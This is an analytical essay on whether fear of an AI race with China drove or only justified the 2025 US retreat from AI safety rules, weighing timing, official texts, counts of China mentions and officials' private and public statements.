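# Did fear of losing to China cause the 2025 US retreat from AI safety rules, or only justify it?

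## What changed in 2025 and how a cause can be told from a justification

In 2025 the US government withdrew its main safety requirements for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) and tried to stop states from enforcing their own. Trump administration officials gave several reasons for deregulating. The best known is the race argument, the claim that US safety rules would slow American AI companies and let China overtake them.

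Some observers think the government acted because it feared losing the AI race to China. Others think it would have done much the same without a Chinese rival, and talked about China because that persuades people.

### The measures

Before the 2025 retreat, the main federal requirements for AI developers came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing a model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That threshold singled out frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, from theft. They also had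 to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model, such as help with biological weapons. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and power. The order did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model.

Six measures make up the turn.

| Date | Measure | What it removed or tried to remove |
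|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Executive Order 14148 | Revoked Biden's AI order, including the reporting duties |
| 23 January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Told agencies to find and undo earlier actions under Biden's order that stood in the way of AI "dominance" |
| 22 May to 1 July 2025 | Moratorium on state AI laws, inside a tax and spending bill | Would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years; failed in the Senate |
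| 3 June 2025 | New name for the AI Safety Institute: Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Dropped "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing office and promised innovators fewer limits |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Advised agencies to limit some funding for states with burdensome AI rules |
| December 2025 | Executive order on a national AI policy framework | Set lawsuits and funding conditions against state AI laws |

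In January, Trump revoked Biden's AI order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 actions together, most of them on other subjects. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), issued three days later, deals only with AI and set the Action Plan in motion. Trump confirmed that the earlier order had revoked Biden's in a letter to Congress, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

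The measures also differ a good deal in how much they changed. The revocation ended duties that companies already had, while renaming the testing office did much less. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the office kept its role in voluntary agreements with developers and in tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Its taskforce on national security testing had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* from NIST, the standards agency that houses the office.

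The remaining measures targeted state AI laws. Their sponsors wanted preemption, in which a federal measure overrides state laws or forbids states to make them. The House passed the moratorium with the rest of its bill by 215 votes to 214 (Washington Examiner, *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*), but the Senate struck it out by 99 to 1 (Insurance Journal, 2025). The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) was milder. It recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, but said Washington should leave "prudent" state laws alone. By December Trump had gone further. A president cannot void a state law by decree, so he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones (Federal Register,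 2025). He also asked advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would spare state laws on child safety and a few other matters.

So the retreat consisted of at least six decisions, which different people made in different months. Fear of China could have caused one of them and had nothing to do with another.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that fear of China drove the retreat. On this account, officials saw Chinese progress, decided that the country could not risk rules that slowed its companies, and removed the rules. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an opinion piece from the International Center for Law & Economics, puts the notion of a race "at the center" of the turn toward deregulation, though its author doubts the race itself. Its evidence is the opening of the Action Plan, a remark by Vice President Vance about Chinese AI, and Defense Secretary Hegseth's case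 for speed in military AI. All of this is public speech in defence of a policy, and officials would probably have talked this way whether or not fear caused the retreat.

A rival explanation is that the fear was a rationalization. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that the belief in giving up regulation to win a race persists because it serves powerful interests: companies prefer freedom to accountability, and politicians like a simple story. But Abiri also writes that national security concerns, not only commercial ones, are at the heart of the race framing. And even if Abiri is right about why the belief persists, that doesn't show why the US government acted in January 2025.

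In *Behind America's New AI Policy*, Xiao (2025) points to the "tech right" as a possible cause other than China. This movement of conservative Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and investors wanted deregulation and disliked "woke culture". Several people from the technology business took government posts in Trump's second term. One of them, the venture capitalist David Sacks, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and played a central part in drafting the AI orders and the Action Plan. Xiao finds the content of the plan close to what the tech right had long wanted. On this account, the appointees' existing views are enough to explain why they deregulated, without any fear of China.

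However, people in the same government can have different motives. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes some advocates of the race story as "true believers" and others as seeking government contracts, looser regulation or investment returns. The second group uses the argument instrumentally, to get something, though a person who does this can also believe it. In government, the most likely believers are the security hawks, officials and legislators whose main concern is China's military and technological power. If this mixed account is right, there is no single answer to whether "the administration" was sincere, and the question has to be asked about each person separately.

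The remaining possibility is that fear of China did not start the retreat but made it larger or easier to enact. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America (not to be confused with David Sacks), told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If that is even half true, invoking China changes outcomes, whatever the speaker's motive. The moratorium seems a plausible example, though the Senate result suggests that the China argument won it few extra votes. PolitiFact reported that its supporters complained about both a patchwork of state laws and harm to competition with China, so concern about the patchwork may have started the effort and the China argument may have added some support.

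### Drivers, rationalizations and sincerity

A counterfactual definition of cause works best for this dispute. A reason is a driver if, without it, the government would not have adopted the policy or would have adopted a clearly different one. It is a rationalization if officials gave it in public for a policy they would have adopted anyway. We can apply these definitions by imagining Washington in 2025 with the same president, appointees and donors, but with China ten years behind in AI, and asking whether Trump would still have revoked Biden's order and whether the House would still have passed the moratorium. The answer can be split, because a reason also counts as a driver if the policy would have been clearly different without it. Hostility to regulation could explain why a measure exists, while fear of China explains why it reaches so far.

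Nobody can run that experiment, but the nearest thing to it is a comparison with the Biden administration. In January 2025 Axios reporters, quoted in Transformer, wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". Those officials restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but also made American developers report their safety tests. Xiao, too, sees both administrations as pursuing technological leadership in different ways. Fear of China, then, does not lead to deregulation by itself.

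Fear of China did not produce a retreat from AI safety rules in 2023, but this weakens the claim that fear drove the 2025 retreat less than it seems to. A driver has to be necessary, but it does not have to be enough on its own. Fear of China could have led to the retreat in 2025 together with a conviction that rules slow companies down.

Under the definitions above, a rationalization can be sincere, although in ordinary speech the word implies a sort of dishonesty. An official might honestly fear China and also dislike regulation, each strongly enough to have led to the repeal on its own. Without the fear, the repeal would still have happened, so the fear counts as a rationalization, even though the official felt it and was thinking about it while drafting the order.

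Fear of China can also cause a decision when the person invoking it is insincere. A lobbyist might tell a senator, without believing it, that state AI laws will hand the future to Beijing. If the senator believes it and votes for preemption for that reason alone, fear of China caused the vote. Proof that a company's chief executive was cynical therefore wouldn't establish why the people with the power to decide acted as they did. Nor would proof that a president was afraid be enough to show that the fear changed anything.

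### Five tests

Political scientists often explain a single decision through process tracing, which means working out what evidence each possible explanation should have left and then looking for it. Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, warns that ideas are harder to study this way than material causes, because they are difficult to measure and often occur alongside other possible causes. For example, the same technology-investor appointee could fear Chinese AI, resent regulation on principle and own shares in companies that stood to gain.

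Evidence can distinguish between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. P(E | D) is the probability of finding evidence E if fear of China was a driver, and P(E | R) is the probability if it was a rationalization. The ratio P(E | D) / P(E | R) is the factor by which E should multiply the odds that fear was a driver. Speeches about beating China have a ratio near 1, since officials would give them in either case, and a thousand such speeches are hardly more informative than one. Evidence with a ratio of 4 would turn even odds into four to one, raising the probability from 50 to 80 per cent. Process tracers call evidence that strongly supports one explanation a "smoking gun". Failure to find one weakens the explanation without eliminating it, according to BetterEvaluation, a guide for people who evaluate programmes, and evidence that confirms one explanation while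 ruling out the others is rare.

**Timing.** If fear of China caused the retreat, the alarm should come before the commitment to deregulate. If fear was only a justification, the commitment should come first and officials should bring up China afterwards. If fear only widened the retreat, the early measures should be unrelated to alarming news about China, and later measures should go further after such news. If some people believed in the threat and others only used it as an argument, almost any sequence is possible, but the believers should have been talking about China for longer.

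Timing can show that a particular event did not cause a particular measure, about as firmly as any evidence can, but it is nearly useless for testing whether a long-standing fear did. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, and the release set off new calls for deregulation. David Sacks then said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind the order. But the Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform of July 2024, six months before R1 came out, so R1 cannot have caused that promise, and Sacks was defending a decision that had already been made. Whoever drafted the platform may well have worried about losing an AI race, a fear that, according to Transformer, Americans have had since 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. R1 could still have influenced the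 moratorium, the Action Plan and the December order, which all came later.

**Private and public speech.** People who act from fear should express it in private too, and their internal arguments should focus on how much a rule would delay the US in competing with China. If the fear was a rationalization, they should talk in private mainly about other things, such as ideology or what donors want. Under the mixed account, some officials would sound the same in private and in public, and others would not. If the China argument merely helped to pass the measures, one might find people who had already settled on a policy discussing how to sell it.

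This tests sincerity well but causation rather poorly, because an official who privately feared China may still have been ready to deregulate anyway. A record of the decision itself could be a smoking gun for causation, such as a memo in which a decision-maker writes that Biden's order could stay if it were not for China. White House papers from 2025 will stay closed for years, and their absence is not evidence against either explanation. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* distinguishes unavailable evidence from evidence that contradicts a hypothesis. Missing evidence limits how sure one can be of an explanation but does not make it false.

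**Consistency with other policies.** If a government fears China, it should accept losses in other areas to hold China back. If it only needs a justification, it will mention China when doing so supports what officials already want, and ignore China otherwise. If power is shared between officials who believe in the threat and officials who only use it as an argument, policy should change with whoever is in charge of the subject. If fear only added to support for measures that had other causes, it would win some votes but not override other aims.

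Besides the reporting duties, Biden's order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks. Trump withdrew that instruction when he revoked the order. Officials thinking mainly about China might have kept it. But someone cancelling 78 items at once may not have read the clause, and six months later the Action Plan recommended stronger enforcement of export controls, the rules that require a government licence to sell advanced AI chips to certain countries.

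The larger difficulty is that people disagree about what winning means. David Sacks describes victory as a world that runs on the American technology stack, meaning US chips, cloud services, models and software. Someone who believes that can support selling American AI chips to China as a way to win the race, even though such sales seem to contradict the race argument. With enough ingenuity, one can reconcile almost any policy with a fear of China. The test is convincing only where officials said beforehand what winning required and then did something else.

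One test is whether the fear varies with commercial interest. If it was sincere and widespread, people with nothing to sell should express it about as strongly as people with a lot to sell. If companies were using it as a justification, the policies they support should favor their products. Nvidia, which sells chips, has called export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic, which sells access to models that compete with Chinese ones, wants tighter controls. Both companies present their position as the way to stay ahead of China.

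The pattern fits instrumental use, but it would also appear if everyone were honest, because a person who thinks the best model decides the race is more likely to found a model company than a chip company. Belief and interest go together here, which is the problem Jacobs warns about. The evidence also concerns only companies, so showing that their arguments caused a federal policy would require evidence that officials listened and would otherwise have acted differently.

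**Behaviour when the argument conflicts with self-interest.** The way around that problem is to look for cases where the race argument works against the interests of the person or company making it. A company that truly fears a Chinese lead should stand by the argument even when it loses money by doing so, and an official with the same fear should stand by it even when donors or allies want the opposite. Someone who used the argument only as a tool should drop it. If the mixed account is right, some people should keep making the argument and others should abandon it. If fear merely contributed to the retreat, officials should keep deregulating even where the argument no longer helps them.

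This test separates belief from convenience better than the other four, but there are few occasions to use it. A speaker may also accept a small loss now to look principled later. The clearest occasions come from 2026, after the decisions they are supposed to explain. In June of that year Trump signed an order on advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. CIO Dive reported that the debut of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had changed the White House's view of the risks. An official who was honestly afraid of China in 2025 could have been more afraid of Mythos a year later, so the new order does not show that the race argument had never mattered much to Trump.

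## Which came first, and what the official documents say

About a month after Biden signed his AI order, and more than a year before DeepSeek released R1, Donald Trump promised to cancel the order, citing free speech. Over the next two years, he and his officials kept that promise and also targeted state AI laws. The reasons they gave in orders, speeches and posts changed over time. They mentioned China less often than the public debate about an AI race would suggest, and usually when discussing something other than AI safety rules.

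### The promise to repeal Biden's order

Trump pledged to cancel Biden's executive order on AI during a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023, the date given in a Snopes fact-check of another line from the speech. He also said he would "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. The Post Millennial reported that he had just claimed Biden's homeland security secretary admitted to turning AI against citizens for their political speech, so he was responding to a complaint about censorship. In the lines that the two outlets quote, he mentions neither China nor the duty of AI companies to report their safety tests.

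Seven months later the Republican Party (2024) put the promise into its platform, which the platform committee approved on 8 July 2024. In two sentences on AI, the party promises to repeal Biden's order because it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and supports AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The burden on innovation was a new reason, added to the older one about speech. The AI passage doesn't mention China, though the drafters were plainly willing to attack it elsewhere. China comes up five times in the rest of the platform, always on trade or defence: its trade status, its purchases of American land and industries, imports of Chinese cars, and the need to counter it militarily.

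The 2024 Republican platform left out the argument about competition with China, although it was already in circulation. In an article on the platform, the Washington Examiner recalled critics' earlier warnings that Biden's order put US dominance over rivals like China at risk. The omission counts only slightly against fear of China as the driver, because parties write platforms to please voters. Fortune (2024) reported that month that AI was not yet a top concern for American voters, and a complaint about leftwing ideas probably stirred Republican voters more than one about Chinese laboratories would have.

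Observers in 2024 offered explanations for the promise that did not depend on China. In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, technology policy analyst Adam Thierer called it a backlash against Biden's attempt to make AI law by decree. Fortune linked the views of JD Vance, Trump's running mate, to his ties with Silicon Valley figures who wanted less AI regulation. But both explanations concern the campaign, and several of the people who wrote AI policy in 2025 had no part in what Trump said in Iowa.

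### DeepSeek and the repeal

DeepSeek's R1 came out on the day of the revocation. It used fewer and weaker chips than its American competitors and cost much less, according to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. The alarm came a week later, on 27 January, when the news about DeepSeek wiped more than $1 trillion off US stocks and Trump called it "a wake-up call for our industries", Fortune (2025) reported.

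David Sacks cited R1 in defending the repeal of Biden's order, complaining that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" (quoted in Transformer).

By then Trump had signed both of his January orders. His staff must have put together the list of cancelled actions before the inauguration, when nobody could have known how markets would react to R1. Sacks's comment therefore looks like justification after the fact.

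Sacks's comment doesn't necessarily misstate anyone's motives, however. He wrote that Trump "was right", and a decision can turn out to be right for a reason the person who made it never considered. Someone who buys fire insurance only because the bank requires it can truthfully say, after a fire, that buying it was right. The comment is misleading only if readers take it to explain why Trump acted.

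The comparison with China was also doubtful, since China had recently adopted AI rules of its own, as Fortune pointed out. Someone might easily overlook those rules either when defending a settled decision or when alarmed and writing in a hurry.

Fear of China that predates DeepSeek also fits this sequence. According to Transformer, a federal commission warned in 2021 that China's progress in AI should concern all Americans. The Biden administration imposed broad restrictions on chip sales to China in October 2022. Trump had already signed an executive order on AI in 2019, which his staff later described as recognizing the importance of American AI leadership to national security. If he or his advisers had worried about China since then, they would have made the same promise, signed the same repeal and welcomed R1 as proof that they had been right. But when Trump and his party promised to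 repeal Biden's order, they did not link it to any such fear.

### The reasons officials wrote down in 2025

The revocation contains almost nothing about AI. The White House text lists Biden's AI order as item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Trump explains the whole list with complaints about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism".

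Three days later, he gave reasons specific to AI in the White House's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that Biden's policies were barriers to innovation and that AI systems should be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Much of this comes from the platform. The complaint about leftwing ideas became one about bias, and the order repeats the phrase "human flourishing", an echo of the campaign that Fortune (2025) noticed at the time. The order adds a policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

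The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), comes closest to the race argument of anything from that week. Officials wrote that Biden's requirements would stifle companies and "threaten American technological leadership", but they didn't say who would take the lead. They also presented the order as Trump "fulfilling his promise", which traces it to his campaign.

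Vance, by then vice president, spoke at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he argued that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established companies and that too much regulation could kill an industry just as it was taking off. He attacked two foreign laws, both European: the Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and the GDPR, a privacy law whose compliance costs he thought too heavy for small firms.

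Later in the speech, Vance said that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI for censorship and surveillance (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He named no country in that passage. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, took the Chinese Communist Party to be one of Vance's three audiences, along with the European Union and big technology companies, which seems a fair reading. Vance promised to block the adversaries' efforts and safeguard American AI, but he did not offer lighter rules as a response to them.

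The White House's AI Action Plan of July is the only one of these texts long enough for a full argument. It mentions China in three places. It recommends that the government test Chinese models for censorship and party talking points. It contrasts America's stagnant energy capacity with China's fast-growing power grid. It also objects to Chinese companies' attempts to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

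The remark about the power grid does support deregulation, since it introduces proposals for faster permits and looser environmental rules, but it has nothing to do with AI safety. In the part of the plan on red tape, the drafters praise the repeal of Biden's order and recommend limits on funding for some states without mentioning China. Their stated reason is that companies need freedom from bureaucracy if the US is to "maintain global leadership in AI".

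The introduction to the plan explicitly explains the repeal. It says the US has to innovate faster than its competitors and remove barriers that hold companies back. It quotes Vance's warning in Paris about paralysing a promising technology, and adds that this is why Trump rescinded Biden's actions on his first day. This is the fullest official statement of motive in these documents, and it mixes competition against unnamed rivals with plain dislike of regulation. Vance gave his speech 22 days after the repeal, so the plan, like Sacks, explains the decision with something that came later. Vance may already have held the same view in January.

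The plan also mentions foreign adversaries about 15 times, mostly in passages on exports, infrastructure security and intelligence. One of these passages treats rivalry as a reason for more safety work. It says the government should test American frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, partly because those models are a preview of what adversaries will soon have. Throughout the plan, worry about foreign powers tends to lead to new tasks for government, such as testing models, checking the location of chips and tightening export controls.

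This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of China was the main reason for removing safety rules. But the pattern may only reflect who wrote each part, if one office drafted the pages on regulation and another the pages on exports. Three men signed the introduction: Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios, and Marco Rubio, who was acting as national security adviser.

In December 2025, Trump signed the order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. According to TheWrap's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order to Preempt State-Level Protections*, one of his main stated concerns was that states could force ideological bias into AI models, and he cited a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination as an example. TheWrap and The Record both report that he also said states were regulating beyond their borders and obstructing interstate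 commerce.

Those reasons suited one purpose of the order, which was to sue states. A draft from November already provided for lawsuits over AI laws that the Justice Department considered unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He'll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules* (2025). A judge can strike down a state law for burdening interstate commerce but not for helping China. The reasons may therefore reflect the planned lawsuits more than Trump's fears. Short news accounts can also easily omit a mention of foreign rivals.

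Trump announced the order on social media on 8 December. "We are beating ALL COUNTRIES at this point in the race," he wrote, in a post that Information Security Buzz reproduces, and he warned that the lead would not last if fifty states were involved in rules and approvals. He was arguing that domestic AI rules would make the US lose the race, but he did not mention China.

### Counting the mentions

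The table counts each use of "China" or "Chinese" in the body of a text, including headings but not the table of contents or footnotes. It leaves out words such as "adversaries", "competitors" and "dominance". For Vance's speech, it covers only the first seven minutes, which contain much of his case against regulation.

| Text | Mentions of China | Subject of those mentions | Reasons given for removing or opposing AI rules |
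|---|---|---|---|
| Republican platform, July 2024 | 5 | Trade and defence | Burden on innovation, leftwing ideas |
| Revocation, 20 January 2025 | 0 | None | None specific to AI |
| AI order, 23 January 2025 | 0 | None | Barriers to innovation, ideological bias |
| Fact sheet on that order | 0 | None | Burden on companies, threat to US leadership |
| Vance in Paris, 11 February 2025 | 0 | None | Harm to a young industry, advantage to established companies |
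| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | 5 | Censorship tests, power grid, standards bodies | Bureaucracy, global leadership |
| Trump's post, 8 December 2025 | 0 | None | Loss of the US lead over all countries |

The zeros are weak evidence that the drafters were unconcerned about China. The body of the Action Plan mentions China five times in 23 pages, or about 0.22 times a page. If mentions fell at random at that rate, a one-page text would contain none about 80 per cent of the time (e^−0.22 ≈ 0.80). An order or a fact sheet of a page or two could therefore easily omit China even if its drafters worried about it as much as the plan's drafters did. The plan itself is more telling, because it had plenty of room to discuss China and none of its five mentions supports removing an AI safety rule.

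If officials used China mainly to persuade people, they should have mentioned it more as resistance to their measures grew. Their measures met little resistance in January. By the time of the Action Plan in July, the Senate had struck out the moratorium on state AI laws, and the December order drew what The Record called an intense backlash from privacy advocates and civil libertarians. The mentions of China don't follow that pattern. There were none in January, five in the much longer Action Plan, and none in the December post, although one post is a small sample of what Trump wrote about state laws that autumn.

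Talk of a race grew over time. The lines of the 2023 pledge that the press quoted do not mention one. The platform makes a general promise to lead the world in emerging industries, the January order uses the word "dominance", and the Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. By December, Trump was claiming that a particular set of rules would make the country lose its lead. He argued this most directly when attacking state laws, which he could not cancel by signing an order, and that is roughly what one would expect if he was using the argument to persuade. But the shock over DeepSeek also came between the January orders and the Action Plan, and growing alarm would have changed the language in the same way.

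Another sign that the White House saw some use in the China argument is its release of endorsements for the Action Plan, archived by the American Presidency Project. In it, staff quoted the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, who wrote that the plan would help the US "beat China in this high-stakes tech race". The staff were willing to let an outsider make the argument more bluntly than officials had in the plan's own pages on regulation.

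### Whether "dominance" means China

Defenders of the race explanation can answer that a count of names proves little, because officials often leave strategic motives out of official texts and everybody in Washington knew which country they had in mind. Journalists also took the Action Plan to be about China, which its introduction does not name. On the day the plan came out, Lai (2025), in *White House Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan to Boost Development*, wrote that it sought US dominance over China. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, described its aim as supremacy "in the race with China". The plan's drafters also compared the AI race to the space race, which the US ran against a single great power. On this reading, the race argument is implicit in the January order and its fact sheet.

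The reading is plausible for the word "race" and weaker for "dominance". Trump and his party use "dominance" for other things too. In their 2024 platform they promised to make America the dominant energy producer in the world, and in February 2025 Trump set up a National Energy Dominance Council. The platform ties energy dominance mostly to drilling and lower prices, with no suggestion that China is about to overtake the US in oil. They would probably have put "dominance" into an AI order whether or not they feared China, so the word is weak evidence on whether that fear caused the retreat or only justified it.

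Wanting to dominate is also different from being afraid of losing. In December Trump boasted that the US was ahead of every country, and in Paris Vance complained about rules made by allies. Even if China had been ten years behind in AI, both men could still have wanted American companies to lead the world and seen regulation as an obstacle.

Diplomatic caution also doesn't explain why China is missing from the Action Plan's pages on red tape, since the plan asks for tests of Chinese models on the next page. A better defence is that the officials who removed AI rules in January didn't need to mention China, however much they feared it, because a president can revoke an earlier president's order without giving a reason.

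## What officials said they feared, in public and in private

The orders and plans of 2025 seldom connect China with AI safety rules, but officials can fear something without writing it into an order. Several people who made AI policy under Biden and Trump described their fears in interviews, and some acted on those fears despite the drawbacks. The evidence that the fear was real is strong for Biden's officials but patchier for Trump's, varying a good deal from person to person.

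### The security establishment before 2025

The National Security Commission on AI, a federal body, warned in 2021 that China's progress should concern all Americans. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Transformer describes the commission as "stacked with industry insiders". The commission asked for more federal money for AI research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Companies with AI to sell stood to gain from the spending and the closer ties, so the commission's warning is poor evidence of disinterested fear. A commercial motive explains the export controls less well, because they reduce American equipment makers' sales. None of these requests was for fewer safety rules, although few existed in 2021.

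Officials can also easily warn about China whether or not they believe the warning. Actions that make powerful enemies are better evidence of real fear, because an official who was only using China as an argument would usually avoid them. Private remarks are also better evidence, because the speaker has less to gain by pretending.

The chip controls of October 2022 are the best example of an action that took sustained effort. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Ben Buchanan, later Biden's special adviser on AI, told Schneider that a handful of officials arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. They spent most of two years getting the controls through the government, while their colleagues were busy with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

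Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalled in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* that Nvidia, then worth less than $400 billion, objected and warned of heavy losses. The officials also knew that Beijing might retaliate, and it did, by restricting exports of the metals germanium and gallium. Sullivan called this "quite manageable" in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026). The officials could expect little public credit, since ChatGPT was still a month away and few people cared about AI.

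Officials probably would not have gone to this trouble unless they believed Chinese AI was a threat, though they did not bear most of the burden themselves. Buchanan now advises Anthropic and other companies, which gives him some reason to remember the controls favorably.

Buchanan also told Schneider that the group defended the controls by talking about nuclear weapons and code-breaking, uses of advanced chips that have nothing to do with AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). He says all of this was true and the controls would be good policy even if AGI never came. But Transformer traces Biden's chip strategy partly to the belief that whichever country reached AGI first would dominate for good. If that is right, officials who clearly feared China still chose the reasons that were easiest to defend, and we can't assume Trump's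 officials wrote down all of theirs.

Axios reporters heard about China in every background conversation with Biden's senior officials. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that the officials also raised ethics, misinformation and job losses, but were "unusually blunt in private" that they judged every move by whether it kept China from getting there first. "Nothing else matters" is the reporters' paraphrase, not a quotation from an official.

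Sullivan put less emphasis on China in public. At a White House briefing on 13 January 2025, five days before the Axios article, a reporter asked him to name the greatest threat to national security. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025), Sullivan said that China or Russia would be the easy answer and chose the speed of AI instead. If Biden's officials were using China as a pretext, we would expect them to mention it more in public than in private, but they seem to have done the opposite.

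However, officials who talk to journalists without being named still hope to influence what the journalists write. These officials also had a policy to justify, since they were imposing new chip controls in their last days in office. An exercise that Sullivan organised in the White House Situation Room in 2022 is better evidence of what officials feared in private. He told The Verge that officials from several agencies had worked through possible outcomes of an AI race with China, from trade wars to real wars and the arrival of AGI. The results are still classified, and officials who only wanted a talking point would have had little reason to hold a secret exercise.

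### The officials of the second Trump administration

The clearest sign of fear in Trump's second administration came from Vance. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He said that if America paused and the People's Republic of China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI" (Douthat 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*).

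Vance's answer is convincing partly because it was unhelpful to him. He admitted that he was unsure whether America should pause, whereas a vice president reciting the race argument would have said that it must never pause. He had read *AI 2027*, a forecast of AI-driven catastrophe by an earlier guest on Douthat's podcast, so he had thought about the question before. But Douthat had already brought up an arms race, which makes the remark less spontaneous than it looks when quoted alone.

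Other parts of the interview fit the race argument less well. The AI dangers Vance raised himself were lonely teenagers attached to chatbots, the end of cybersecurity and trouble with communications in space. Earlier, while discussing trade, he complained that American regulation was "incredibly rewarding to software" and punished people who make physical things. So he disliked regulation in general, but thought it had burdened software too little compared with manufacturing.

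A pause would also go much further than anything in Biden's order. Someone could believe that a pause would let China dominate the world and still see no danger in companies sending their test results to the Commerce Department. The interview came out on 21 May, the day before the House passed the moratorium on state AI laws, and Vance did not mention state laws when he talked about AI.

David Sacks used the race argument more directly than Vance, but he described AI in much calmer terms. In August 2025 he announced that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*), referring to predictions that a single model would suddenly improve itself and leave every competitor behind. Sacks saw the leading models "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" while companies kept overtaking one another, and he called AGI overhyped. He still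 wanted America to win, and thought competition among five American companies would help.

If Sacks was right, falling a few months behind China would be a commercial setback from which American companies could probably recover. That is worth worrying about, but it is far less serious than enslavement. The time a company spends on a safety report would also matter less, because no rival would gain a permanent lead in the meantime.

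Sriram Krishnan, the White House senior policy adviser on AI, held similar views. According to Transformer, he called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". At a conference in September 2025 he defined the race much as Sacks does, as getting most of the world onto the American technology stack, for the sake of both the economy and national security. "The metric is market share," he said, in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He suggested that this share could be measured by counting how much text the models process, but Axios pointed out that this would be hard to do for Chinese systems. Without a reliable measure, it would also be hard to show that a safety rule was making America lose the race.

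People who talk about beating China can therefore be afraid of quite different things. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) provides useful names for the difference. Under the dominance doctrine, the first country to build AI far beyond human ability could disarm all its rivals and stay on top. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but doesn't let one country overpower the rest. Vance's answer to Douthat is close to the dominance doctrine, while Sacks and Krishnan are closer to the replacement doctrine. The paper notes that many experts hedge between doctrines, and Vance himself expected the economic change to be fairly slow.

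Less is known about what the others feared. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told an audience of technologists in April 2025 that AI would be central to a "Golden Age of America", according to Hausenloy (2025). He sounds ambitious rather than alarmed, but he could still have been afraid in private. Mike Waltz, Trump's first national security adviser of the term, was a more obvious security hawk. Hausenloy counts him among those who regard AI as the defining front in a new cold war. Marco Rubio, who harshly criticized Beijing as a senator, signed the introduction to the Action Plan with Sacks and Kratsios. He evidently accepted its case for deregulation, but the introduction doesn't name China, so his signature doesn't show whether China was his reason.

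### Who decided the rules at home

In April 2025, Hausenloy thought that "accelerationists" (investors and companies that want AI to develop with as few restraints as possible), rather than security hawks, had the most power over Trump's AI policy. He wrote that they used competition with China "as a shield against regulation". Elsewhere in the article, he put the more aggressive hawks alongside them. This was one commentator's judgement, and he made it before most of the measures against state laws.

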